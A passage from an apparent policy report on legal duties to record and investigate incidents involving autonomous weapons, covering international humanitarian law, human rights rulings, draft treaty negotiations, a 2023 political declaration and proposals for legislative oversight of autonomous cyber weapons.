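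Few legal rules cover these records. The Geneva Conventions require states to search for people alleged to have committed grave breaches, and Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to report breaches and, where appropriate, start disciplinary or criminal proceedings. Neither specifies what a weapon must record. A death that seems to have been caused by a technical fault may not prompt a criminal inquiry. Human rights law can require more. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that Germany had a duty to investigate the Kunduz tanker strike effectively, and found that it had done so.

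The December 2025 draft was more specific about incidents. Under it, states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" to investigate, report and act on those that may involve violations of humanitarian law. This would cover the farmers' deaths even if no one suspected a war crime. But an internal inquiry would not have to be independent or public, and the draft did not require states to keep logs.

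In September the negotiators cut a clause on traceability and explainability that the ICRC had urged states to keep. The clause would have given investigators a basis for demanding a record of how the vehicle chose its targets. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) adds that the final version narrowed its scope from international law as a whole to humanitarian law, which leaves out the human rights duty to investigate. When presenting the report to the preparatory committee, the chair said it still contained measures on responsibility and accountability, according to the United Nations transcript.

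A separate political declaration, which the United States developed in 2023, calls for documentation that a state's own defence personnel can audit. West counted 54 endorsing states in 2024, but the declaration is not binding and does not give outsiders access to the documentation. Malik and colleagues point out that a state could keep a complete internal record and disclose none of it. For autonomous cyber weapons, they propose notifying a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorisation and letting it question the responsible reviewers in private. At most one of the six national oversight bodies they examined could lawfully receive such a notification today.

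Courts could give states another reason to keep records by placing the burden of proof on them. In the Chora case, the Netherlands lost because it could not adequately justify its choice of target. If a court took the same approach to the farmers' deaths, a state that had not recorded the vehicle's sensor data would have trouble defending the attack.
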